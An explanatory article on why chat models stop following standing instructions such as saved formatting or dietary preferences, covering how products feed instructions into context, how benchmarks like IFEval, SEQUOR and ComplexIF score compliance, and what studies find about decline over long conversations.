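# Why chat models stop following standing instructions, and how training affects it

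## How a standing instruction reaches a chat model

A standing instruction is an instruction or preference that a person gives a chat model once and expects every later reply to respect until the person changes it. Two examples are "Never use bullet points" and "I am vegetarian". The second is irrelevant to most conversations but should affect every recipe the model suggests. Chat models are language models that developers have trained to hold conversations, and people mostly use them through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These products let users store their preferences, and companies that build on the models write their own standing instructions, which are often pages long. The models frequently follow standing instructions at first and later stop. Compliance means that a reply satisfies the standing instructions that apply to it, and instruction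 drift is a fall in compliance over a conversation while the instruction is still in force.

Suppose a user saves the line "never use bullet points" in a chat product's settings, then starts a conversation about planting a garden. The first nine replies are in ordinary paragraphs, but the tenth, on which vegetables to sow in which month, is a bulleted list. The user has not withdrawn the instruction or said anything more about formatting.

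Complaints of this sort are easy to find on vendors' forums. In *Why does personalization work perfectly one day and get ignored the next?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ginasandra described saved settings that shaped ChatGPT's tone well one day and seemed "just a suggestion" in a new chat the next. Such posts illustrate the problem from the user's side, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, since satisfied users have little reason to start a thread.

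A lapse at the tenth reply does not by itself show drift. If a model has a 95% chance of complying in each reply, from the start of a conversation to the end, and each reply is independent of the others, about 40% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one lapse. Establishing a decline requires measurements over many conversations.

### What the model reads

A chat model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, including the standing instruction. For each reply, the software around the model supplies the whole conversation again, and the model reads all of it before writing. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call Claude from their own programs, describes the interface as stateless, so developers send the full history each time. They can also write the earlier replies by hand and have Claude continue from there. OpenAI likewise describes each request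 to its models as independent and stateless. Both companies can store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still needs the old text as input, and OpenAI bills for all of it with every reply.

The context is all the text the model can read when it writes its next reply. The model processes this text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, including both the input and the reply.

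When the user in the example sends a tenth message, the context looks roughly like this, though products differ in the details and the order:

1. The system prompt, which is text that usually comes from a developer and sets how the model should behave.
2. The user's custom instructions, here the single line "never use bullet points".
3. Notes from memory, if the product has picked any out.
4. The user's nine earlier messages and the model's nine replies.
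5. The tenth message.

The four-word line about bullet points comes after a system prompt that can run to several thousand words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps supply this prompt at the start of every conversation, while developers who call Claude directly do not get it and write their own. The November 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers the company's products, grounds for refusal, doses of children's medicine, elections, tone and, in one sentence, when to use bullet points.

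The model combines all this through attention. For each token it is about to write, it computes a weight for every token already in the context and draws more heavily on those with large weights. It does this many times in parallel, and each time the weights add up to one, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. If "never use bullet points" has enough influence when the model is about to begin a new line, a bullet mark becomes less likely there. An instruction can only shift the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. It cannot remove any of them as options.

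### Where products keep the preference

A custom instruction is the most direct way to store a standing instruction, because the product inserts it into each new conversation. Mistral's *Set custom instructions* says that in Work, the company's assistant, the instructions go into the context of every task, along with the prompt, the attached files and whatever else the task draws on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. For a similar effect, it refers developers to the system message, which suggests that the two work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features*, Claude's account-wide preferences apply to every conversation, its project instructions apply only to chats inside one project, and its styles govern the tone and format of replies.

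A new instruction may not apply to conversations that have already started. Mistral applies it only to tasks that begin after the user saves it. According to one passage on OpenAI's help page, changes take effect immediately in existing conversations, but according to another, they apply only to future ones.

Memory is less direct. A product stores notes or past conversations, then selects some of them to feed back to the model later. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as an explicit "remember". In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws notes from past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole system around that process. Memory still does not retain every detail, and ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every reply, according to OpenAI's *Memory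 in ChatGPT*. In *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, the company recommends an explicit saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, including communication preferences, and keeps a separate memory for each project. It can also search past chats, but the model has to call a search tool before any of the old text enters the context.

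Gemini has a similar feature, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as one example. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini determines whether a user's custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with an answer. That test seems reasonable for a dietary preference, which matters when the conversation turns to food. It works badly for a formatting rule such as "never use bullet points", which applies to answers on any topic.

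### Why a model follows instructions at all

Saving a custom instruction only adds words to the model's context. Whether those words change the reply depends on training, and nothing forces the model to follow them. To enforce a ban on bullet points, a programmer could instead write a filter that deletes bullet marks from finished replies.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably carry out requests. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into a chat model. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, and much of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the replies in example conversations. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies, one marked as better, to make replies like the better one more likely. In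 reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Models learn to give the system prompt precedence over other messages through the same process, using supervised or reinforcement learning. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, note that people often compare this precedence to privilege in computing, where an operating system blocks ordinary users from changing protected files. Learned precedence is less secure, because it can fail through ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate attack.

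In one of their test cases, a system prompt sets up an assistant that writes sales emails and rules out other topics. The user then asks for a cold email to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. Given the same system prompt, GPT-4o followed the rule and steered the user back to sales, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote the email. This is a single example, and both models date from 2024.

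The position of an instruction matters for the same reason. Mu and colleagues took an existing test in which the user's message contains a task and some checkable requirements, and moved the requirements into the system prompt. A model that could follow them in the user's message did not always follow them there, and specific training helped. So a model might follow "never use bullet points" when a user types it into the chat, but less reliably when the same words come from a settings page.

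OpenAI also uses information from people's custom instructions, unless they opt out, to train its models to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it". The last phrase points to the opposite error, in which a model applies a stored preference to conversations where it isn't relevant.

### Four ways the example can fail

The user sees only that the tenth reply contains a list that should not be there. At least four different faults could have caused this, and a fix for one may not help with another.

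The instruction may be missing from the context. This is unlikely if the user saved it as a custom instruction and the product includes it every time. It is quite possible if the user only mentioned the preference in an earlier chat, because then the memory system has to select it. In Claude, a preference that the user gave inside one project may not reach a chat outside it. An instruction typed at the start of a very long conversation can also disappear when software shortens the early messages to fit the context window. A developer can usually check by reading the text that the model received, but an ordinary user cannot. ChatGPT sometimes lists the memories and settings that contributed to a reply, though OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

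An instruction can also be present but have no effect on the reply. A developer can test for this by generating the tenth reply many times with the line in place and many times with it deleted. If bullet points turn up equally often, the line has no effect. This can happen even when nothing conflicts with the instruction. Mu and colleagues observed that models of early 2025 still frequently failed to follow their system prompts without any such conflict in the conversation. Anthropic evidently still sees a need to guard against this, since the system prompt in its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) mentions a reminder that the company may attach to a user's message to help Claude "keep its instructions over long conversations". The reminder doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

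A third possibility is that the model recalls the instruction without applying it. When asked what the user prefers, the model correctly answers "no bullet points", but its next long answer is still a list. This can be hard to distinguish from the instruction having no influence, because the question itself directs the model to the stored line. A correct answer shows that the model can retrieve the preference when asked, but not whether the preference had any effect while the model was writing about vegetables.

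OpenAI tests the two abilities separately. One of its memory tests checks whether ChatGPT can use a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. Another checks whether it acts on a preference, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals when a vegetarian asks for help with meal preparation. According to OpenAI's results, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Because the tests pose different questions, the 11.5-point gap in 2026 doesn't measure how often ChatGPT recalled a preference and then ignored it. In some of the failures, the preference may never have reached the context.

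Finally, something else, often another instruction, may outweigh the standing instruction. In Mistral's Work, the instructions in an active Skill (a stored procedure for a particular kind of task) take precedence over the user's custom instructions by design. Anthropic lets organizations attach instructions to every message their members send, and warns that if two of these instructions contradict each other, Claude may not reliably follow either.

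In the bullet-point example, the user's instruction may conflict with Anthropic's own prompts. The September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 permits lists when the content is complex enough for them to help, but adds that Claude should always leave out bullet points when the person has explicitly asked for that. The November prompt for Opus 5 includes the permission without the addition. A month-by-month sowing calendar might be complex enough to qualify. Most people would assume that the user's explicit request takes priority, but under the Opus 5 prompt the model has to rely on its training for this. One conversation can also involve both prompts, because users can switch models partway through and Anthropic's safeguards redirect some questions from Fable models to Opus 5. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model, it said this redirection happened in under 5% of sessions.

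A standing instruction can also compete with a habit from training, which doesn't appear anywhere in the context. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggested reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its developers told it not to. Breunig (2026) gives a recent example in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. The Fable 5.1 prompt tells Claude to avoid the word "honestly", and Breunig guesses that the overuse was hard to train out or was reported too late. Formatting habits may be more stubborn. The earlier Fable 5 prompt told Claude to write reports and explanations without bullet points unless the person asked for a list. Breunig thought the model complied by packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs, so it was still writing lists, just without the bullets. This is one reader's impression, but a check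 that only looks for bullet marks would pass such replies.

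## How compliance with standing instructions is measured

To test whether a chat model follows a standing instruction such as "never use bullet points", a tester gives the instruction, holds a conversation and checks the replies for bullets. The result depends on which replies the tester checks, what decides whether a reply complies, and how a reply scores if it follows some instructions and breaks others, so different tests can give the same model very different scores. Most tests break instructions down into constraints, which are single checkable requirements on a reply, such as a length limit or a banned word.

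### Which replies count

One way to measure compliance is to score every reply. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations of 50 turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Its main measure is per-turn accuracy, the share of conversations in which the reply at a given turn satisfies every constraint in force. Instruction drift would appear as a fall in this figure from early turns to late ones. But the figure can also change because the questions differ from turn to turn, and some make an instruction harder to follow. Averaging over 200 invented users, each with their own 50 questions, evens out the effect of single questions, but not of a trend that many of the conversations share.

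One way to measure compliance is to ask the same probe question at every turn. For example, after a user mentions being vegetarian, the tester might repeatedly ask for a dinner recipe, using a separate copy of the conversation each time so that earlier probes don't become part of the context. Only the preceding text varies, which makes the turns easier to compare. However, the probe covers only one kind of request, and a question about dinner is an obvious reminder of a dietary preference.

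The design that takes the least work tests compliance once, at the end of the conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores only the final reply, which must satisfy every constraint from earlier in the conversation. A single score can't show when the model stopped complying, although testers can compare conversations of different lengths.

Results also depend on who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF, one of two strong models wrote them in advance, and every model under test continues from the same text. This makes the comparison between models fair, but a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) found that, with models of its time, scores on some tasks rose over the conversation because the models picked up the style of the scripted replies, and called the improvement illusory. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own replies, including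 any lapses, which is closer to ordinary use.

### Programs and model judges

A short program can check many constraints, but even simple checks sometimes give wrong results. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test that relies entirely on programs. One example instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks make an exact text match fail. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. The loose check tries eight versions of the reply, including the original and versions without asterisks, without the first line or without the last line, and accepts the reply if any version passes. As a result, it can accept replies that break the instruction, such as one that is slightly too long but passes once its first line is removed.

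No simple program can reliably tell whether a recipe is vegetarian or a tone is friendly. For such constraints, testers use a model judge, a language model that decides whether another model's reply complies. Xu and colleagues gave the same replies to three judges and found that the choice of judge shifted a model's score by 7.1 percentage points on average. Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of verdicts, but about 90% of items passed whichever judge was used, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Agreement beyond chance was only moderate. The ranking of models hardly changed from judge to judge. Judged scores are therefore useful for comparing models under the same judge, but much less useful for comparing results from different tests.

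The wording of a criterion can also mislead a judge. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe a criterion requiring a poem to "avoid alliteration". The judge flagged "his heart" as alliteration until they rewrote the criterion to define poetic alliteration. They also edit a reply so that the correct verdict changes, then confirm that the judge's verdict changes too.

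They also object to checking replies with a program, because a nonsensical reply can pass IFEval if it avoids commas. The objection is fair, though they work at Surge AI, which supplies expert-written criteria of the kind they recommend. For standing instructions, a more common problem may be a reply that follows the wording but defeats the purpose, like the disguised lists that Breunig noticed.

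### Credit for each constraint or only for all

Suppose that k constraints apply to a reply. Let v₁ be 1 if the reply meets the first constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to vₖ. The two usual scores are:

- Per-constraint score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k
- All-or-nothing score = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

Testers can score a reply by the share of constraints it meets, or by an all-or-nothing score that is 1 if it meets every constraint and zero otherwise. A reply that meets two of three constraints gets 67% on the first and zero on the second. Testers then average these scores over many replies. Per-turn accuracy is the average all-or-nothing score across conversations at one turn.

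Papers name compliance metrics less consistently than they calculate them. IFEval's "prompt-level" accuracy counts a reply as correct only if it meets every constraint. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same name for the per-constraint score, which is the average share of constraints that a reply meets.

The difference between per-constraint and per-task scores grows quickly with the number of constraints. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets three together 73% of the time (0.9³) and ten together 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In the part of ComplexIF that uses judges, tasks had 6.8 items on average, and models met 90.6% of individual items but passed between 53.0% and 76.5% of tasks.

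Real lapses are not fully independent. In the part of ComplexIF that uses programs, the average model passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The success rate per constraint never rose above 40.1%, so if lapses were independent, the average model would pass at most about 16% of tasks with two constraints and 6% with three. Successes evidently cluster in some tasks and some models, so multiplying the rates for each constraint gives too low an estimate here.

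All-or-nothing scoring suits a user who has given three standing instructions and wants all of them followed. But it can make a model appear to drift if a test adds constraints during the conversation, because the score will usually fall even when the model follows each constraint as well as before. To show drift, a test needs either a fixed number of constraints or a per-constraint score. A score of 100% is also not always the right comparison. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), a test with images, the people who wrote the reference answers followed 94% of the instructions given so far at each turn.

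### From IFEval to longer conversations

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, and each prompt is a single message. Under the strict check, GPT-4 in November 2023 met 83.6% of the individual constraints and satisfied every constraint on 76.9% of the prompts. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80%.

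Multi-IF (2024) expanded IFEval's prompts into three-turn conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, counts 4,501 of them in eight languages. Each turn adds instructions, and *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) describes the aim as checking whether the model follows all of them throughout. A model trained for *VerIF* (2025) scored 84.5% on IFEval but 54.0% on the third turn of Multi-IF. The growing number of constraints, rather than forgetting, could account for most of this gap, since a model that independently met each of three constraints 84.5% of the time would meet all three only 60% of the time. The comparison is rough, because an IFEval prompt can contain more than one constraint.

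*MultiChallenge* (2025) tests standing instructions more directly. One of its four categories, instruction retention, covers general instructions that a user gives at the start and expects the model to follow throughout. It uses human-written criteria for each conversation instead of the fixed list of program checks. The test is small, with 273 conversations averaging five turns, and only 69 of them concern instruction retention, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026). With 69 conversations, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction.

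Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether high IFEval scores reflected a general skill. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 real user requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, which suggests that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's short list of constraints. Scores have since risen, and in 2026 Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, listed xAI's Grok 4.20 in first place with 82.9%. IFBench also has a multi-turn version, in which the user asks for an answer and then asks the model to rewrite it under a constraint. Because the constraint is always in the latest message, the test doesn't measure whether a model keeps following an instruction in later turns.

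*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) added system prompts and had people write both the prompts and the criteria for judging replies. Its 1,645 conversations test complex instructions in a single message, instructions carried over from earlier turns, or instructions in a system prompt. A model judge checks the last reply, which passes only if it meets every criterion. In November 2025, GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-message conversations, 73.9% of those with carried-over instructions and 72.8% of those with system prompts.

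The last two results are about equal, even though the system-prompt conversations have more criteria on average (9.8) than the carried-over ones (6.1). If GPT-5 missed each criterion independently of the others, it would have missed about 3% of criteria in the system-prompt conversations and 5% in the carried-over ones, compared with 2% for single messages. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model's final reply had failed.

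The newest results vary widely, partly because the number and type of constraints differ so much:

| Test | Constraints per reply | Length | Best score | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 1 or 2 | 1 message or 3 turns | 82.9% (Grok 4.20, 2026) | Ai2 |
| AdvancedIF | 6 to 10 on average, depending on the group | 1 to 11 turns on average, depending on the group | 77.9% (GPT-5, November 2025) | He and colleagues |
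| ComplexConstraints | 10 to 40 | 1 message | 40.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, June 2026) | Mehta and colleagues |
| ComplexIF, checked by programs | 1 to 3 | 4 to 10 turns | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, November 2026) | Xu and colleagues |
| ComplexIF, mostly checked by judges | 1 to 20 | 1 to 10 turns | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, November 2026) | Xu and colleagues |

The low scores alone don't show that models lose instructions over a conversation. ComplexConstraints has no conversation, and its best score is what a model would get if it met each criterion independently about 96% of the time. ComplexIF's program checks use IFBench's awkward constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, and the average model failed two-thirds of the tasks that had only one such constraint.

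Opus 4.6 also had an advantage in the judged part of ComplexIF. The model wrote the criteria, and Xu and colleagues kept only tasks it had solved at least once in up to eight attempts. Their comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a judge's errors do to the result

To test their judge before using it, Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 wrote two answers to each pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to break it. The judge the researchers chose, GPT-oss-120B, passed 88.3% of the compliant answers and wrongly passed 0.7% of the violations. GLM-4.7, another candidate, passed more of the compliant answers (91.1%), but GPT-oss-120B was more efficient to run.

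These two rates determine how true compliance appears in the results when there is one constraint:

Measured compliance = 0.883 × true compliance + 0.007 × (1 − true compliance)

If true compliance fell from 90% to 60%, the measured figure would fall from about 80% to 53%. The judge's errors lower the figure at both points and reduce the fall from 30 points to 26. If the error rates and the number of constraints stay constant, these errors could not produce a measured decline when true compliance is unchanged.

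SEQUOR's judge checks each constraint separately, so its errors can add up as a conversation gains constraints. If those errors are independent, a flawless model's score would fall from 88% with one constraint to 69% with three (0.883³). Some of the decline that SEQUOR reports in such conversations may therefore come from the judge.

The error rates are uncertain. Canaverde and colleagues inspected only a subset of the answers by hand, so some of the supposedly compliant answers may have broken the constraint, and the judge would have been right to reject those. The violations were also deliberate, which probably makes them easier to catch than near misses, such as a reply that runs three words over a limit. If drifting models mostly produce near misses, the judge may pass more than 0.7% of their violations.

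### Why multiple choice flatters models

When testing whether a model follows a preference, such as a liking for traditional inns, the tester can let the model answer freely or offer it options. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, compared these formats in RealPref, a test with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Each preference comes with an open question, a four-option multiple-choice version, and true-or-false versions about a single option.

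To test how much the question format gives away, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was given the questions without the conversation history, so it had no way of knowing the preference. It got 56.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On true-or-false questions it got 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In multiple-choice tests, the options can reveal the answer. One invented user avoids gym routines because she finds them monotonous, and asks how to stay active. Three options are gym classes, a structured home program and a weightlifting schedule, and the fourth is community dance events. A model can pick the dancing because it is the odd one out. This is hard to avoid when the preference is a dislike, since the wrong options all have to contain the disliked thing. True-or-false questions remove the comparison between options, but they still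 show the model a candidate answer.

Open questions are closest to real use, and they separated the GPT-5 models from the others much more clearly. They require a judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. Its scores correlated well with human ones on 100 sampled items (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Replies score higher on awareness if they mention the preference, so a model that gives a vegetarian a good lentil recipe without mentioning their diet could score badly despite complying fully. The alignment score is therefore the better measure of compliance. PrefEval, an earlier test of preferences, judged open answers only as right or wrong.

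### Constraints that models meet anyway

When the user writes in English, a model will nearly always answer in proper English, even without an instruction to do so. A high score on this constraint is therefore not evidence of instruction following, and including it in a test can hide drift. Suppose a model would meet a constraint in 90% of its replies by default. If the instruction had full effect at the start of a conversation and none at the end, compliance would fall only from 100% to 90%. If the default rate were 30%, the same loss would lower compliance from 100% to 30%.

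Canaverde and colleagues collected constraints from real conversations and filtered out those that models often satisfy without being told to. For each constraint, they had small models (three to seven billion parameters) answer 100 tasks without it. They kept the constraint only if each of three judges found that at least 70% of the answers broke it. Larger models may behave differently, so some constraints in the final set may still be easy for the models under test.

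The same issue affects the garden conversation. If the model would have answered the first nine questions in paragraphs even without the instruction, the instruction may never have had much effect, and the bulleted calendar may have been the first reply where this was visible.

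## How compliance changes over a long conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues measured instruction drift in two copies of the same model as they talked to each other (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, 2024). Each copy had its own system prompt from a set of 100 that the researchers had written. One was "Always reply in French", and others set an answer format, a character or a fact to remember. The copies talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a fixed probe question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had a short program score the new reply from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the program's estimated probability that the reply was in French.

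Across 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, gradually stopped following its system prompt and began to follow its partner's. For instance, the copy with the French prompt could start to sound joyful if its partner's prompt demanded lots of joy. The model still drifted when the partner had no system prompt, so competition from a second instruction can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues suspected that the prompt receives less of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

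These results are dated, since GPT-3.5, the other model in the study, is also from 2023. The conversation partner was also a chat model, and few people write like one. A partner that is always joyful gives the model many examples to imitate, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of the partner. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) later made the same criticism.

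### Fifty turns with constraints from real chats

SEQUOR avoids this problem, because its user messages do not depend on the model's replies. It has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns. To find realistic constraints, Canaverde and colleagues had a model search the English part of a collection of one million chats from 2023. After filtering, 1,446 constraints remained, including "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". The researchers left out constraints on content, so these concern form and style. The results therefore apply more to instructions like "never use bullet points" than to ones like "I am vegetarian".

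The benchmark has five regimes, which differ in how constraints enter the conversation. Two of the regimes come in two versions, making seven sets of 200 conversations. The invented users and their questions are the same in every set. The table shows how far per-turn accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50 in four of the regimes:

| Regime | Constraints | Average fall, 11 models | Fall for the best model |
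|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One at turn 1 | 26% | up to 12% |
| Tuples | Three at turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| Add | One at turn 1, then two more at intervals of 5 or 10 turns | 63% | 40% |
| Everything | Additions and replacements at random points | 27% | 9% |

Ten of the 11 models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and some are small or date from 2024 and 2025. The best performer, Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from March 2026, was the only proprietary model. The paper's abstract gives losses of more than 11%, 40% and 9%, which match the best model's results, but it doesn't identify them as such. A reader could easily mistake 11% for the typical loss with one constraint, when the average was more than twice that.

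The main text also leaves unclear whether the percentage falls are in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. If accuracy started at 80%, a fall of 26 points would leave 54%, while a relative fall of 26% would leave about 59%. For the 63% fall, the two readings would leave 17% and about 30%, respectively.

A rough calculation favors reading the reported falls as percentage points rather than relative declines. Suppose accuracy with one constraint starts at 85% and falls by 26 points to 59%. If a model follows or breaks each constraint independently, accuracy with three constraints would start at 61% (0.85³) and end at 21% (0.59³), a fall of 41 points. In the Add regime, accuracy would start at 85% with one constraint and end at 21% with three, a fall of 64 points. These results are close to the reported 38 and 63. If the 26 were a relative decline instead, the other two would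 be 59% and 71%, which fit less well. This evidence is weak because the 85% starting figure is assumed and real lapses are not fully independent.

The calculation also suggests that the 63% figure is weak evidence of forgetting, because much of the fall comes from going from one constraint to three. Canaverde and colleagues conclude that models find constraints harder when they arrive in stages. The evidence is that once the third constraint has arrived, the Add regime has the lowest accuracy of all, below the Tuples regime with the same number of constraints. This is surprising, because two of the Add regime's constraints are more recent. Adding constraints in stages therefore seems to lower accuracy somewhat, but by less than the gap between 63% and 38%.

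### What happens when the user gives a new constraint

In the fifth regime, Replace, the user swaps the constraint for a new one every 5 or 10 turns. Average accuracy returns to its first-turn level at each swap, even at turn 41. Because the other regimes use the same questions, their decline can't be due to the later questions being much harder. The models also haven't lost their general ability to follow instructions in a long context. The age of the instruction evidently matters more than the length of the conversation. Length still has some effect, because accuracy often fell faster after a swap than it had at the start.

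A new constraint might work better than an old one for at least two reasons. It appears in the latest message, close to the reply the model is about to write, and the model has not yet broken it. Once a model has broken a rule at turn 20, the context for turn 21 contains a reply that breaks it, and models tend to continue in the style of the text they have read. SEQUOR cannot separate these explanations because swapping constraints changes both factors at once.

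Restating an old constraint makes it recent again, but the earlier replies stay in the context. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models from 2026, six of which failed at least once. They restated the constraint after each of the 79 failures, and their recovery rates imply that the model recovered fully in 49 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 53%. Restating the constraint therefore helps in most cases, but some replies break a constraint the user has just repeated. The age of the instruction can't be the main problem in those cases.

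A simpler explanation for drift is that the instruction is no longer in the context. When a SEQUOR conversation outgrows a model's context window, the software drops the oldest messages. In the Single regime, the constraint is in the first message, so some of the 26% fall could come from models that no longer had the text. Missing text cannot explain the 27% fall in average accuracy in the Everything regime, because the user has stated every active constraint within the last 15 turns, recently enough for it to be in the context. However, this regime also varies how many constraints apply at once, so part of that fall may have nothing to do with drift.

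### Characters that fade over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied much longer conversations and a different kind of standing instruction. A system prompt assigned the model one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt or the computer HAL 9000. They tested seven models from 2025 or slightly earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models whose size is public had between 4 and 49 billion parameters. Each dialogue ran for over 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for practical help in others, using questions from real chats, such as a request for help with a four-day trip to Lyon.

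The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from the start to the end, and added the same test questions at every cut, because generating a separate long dialogue for every question would have cost too much. This is a larger-scale version of the probe method from Li and colleagues' study.

The models stayed in character less well as both kinds of dialogue went on, and the decline was greater when the user wanted practical help. A model judge gave later replies lower marks for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers came to match the character's known traits less and the answers of the same model without a character more. The models seem to have been returning to their default behavior. The gardener in the earlier example would then go back to bulleted lists if the model tends to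 use them.

At each cut in the same dialogues, the researchers also tested new instructions with questions from IFBench, which put a precise constraint, such as using four different conjunctions, in the latest message. Accuracy moved up and down, but most of the changes were not statistically significant. After about 100 rounds, the models played the character from the system prompt noticeably less faithfully but followed a new constraint about as well as before. This matches the recovery in SEQUOR's Replace regime, although a character is a much looser instruction than a ban on pronouns, so scoring it relies more on the judge. The judge's agreement with a human rater was substantial but far from perfect (0.65, where 1 is perfect).

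Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their dialogues have more rounds than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, so results from early in the dialogues are more relevant to ordinary use than results from the end.

### Voice agents

Companies also give standing instructions to voice agents, which handle tasks such as insurance claims over the phone. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these agents keep following a procedure from the system prompt after the caller interrupts. For each interruption, a model judge compared the agent's next reply with one from GPT-4o Audio, an OpenAI model from 2024, and chose the reply that did more to advance the procedure.

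The researchers then estimated how the chance of winning this comparison changed with each further turn. It fell for 24 of the 26 model configurations. The exceptions were configurations of two OpenAI models, GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2. Open-weight models declined about 3.3 times as fast as closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The average change in log-odds per turn was −0.053 for open-weight models and −0.016 for closed ones. At these rates, an open-weight model that won half of its comparisons at some point would win about 26% of them 20 turns later, and a closed model would win 42%.

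A model's win rate against GPT-4o Audio may fall because the model is getting worse or because GPT-4o Audio holds up better than most models in long calls. The difference between open and closed models is more certain, because both groups face the same opponent. Salimi and colleagues suggest that open-weight models train mostly on short exchanges, but they can't separate the effect of this from that of model size or speech handling. Speech handling probably accounts for some of the gap, since most of the open-weight models did about 8 points better with a transcript than with audio, while the closed models in that comparison, all from Google, did about equally well with either.

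### Evidence that compliance holds steady or levels off

The steepest declines in these studies come from older or smaller models. Zhu and Yuan's study has the best evidence on whether stronger models decline too. Each conversation in the study has one constraint. Later questions stay on topic and don't repeat the constraint, but they may make it harder to follow. For example, after a user asks for exactly three bullet points in every reply, the questions call for longer and longer explanations. A reply passes only if it satisfies the constraint and answers the question.

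Averaged over the seven models, 90.9% of replies passed at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with little change in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost 4 points, three other models gained 4, and DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 100% throughout. These small changes mean very little because there were only 25 replies per model at each turn, so a single reply changes the score by 4 points. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.4% overall, but its scores in the five constraint categories average 89%.

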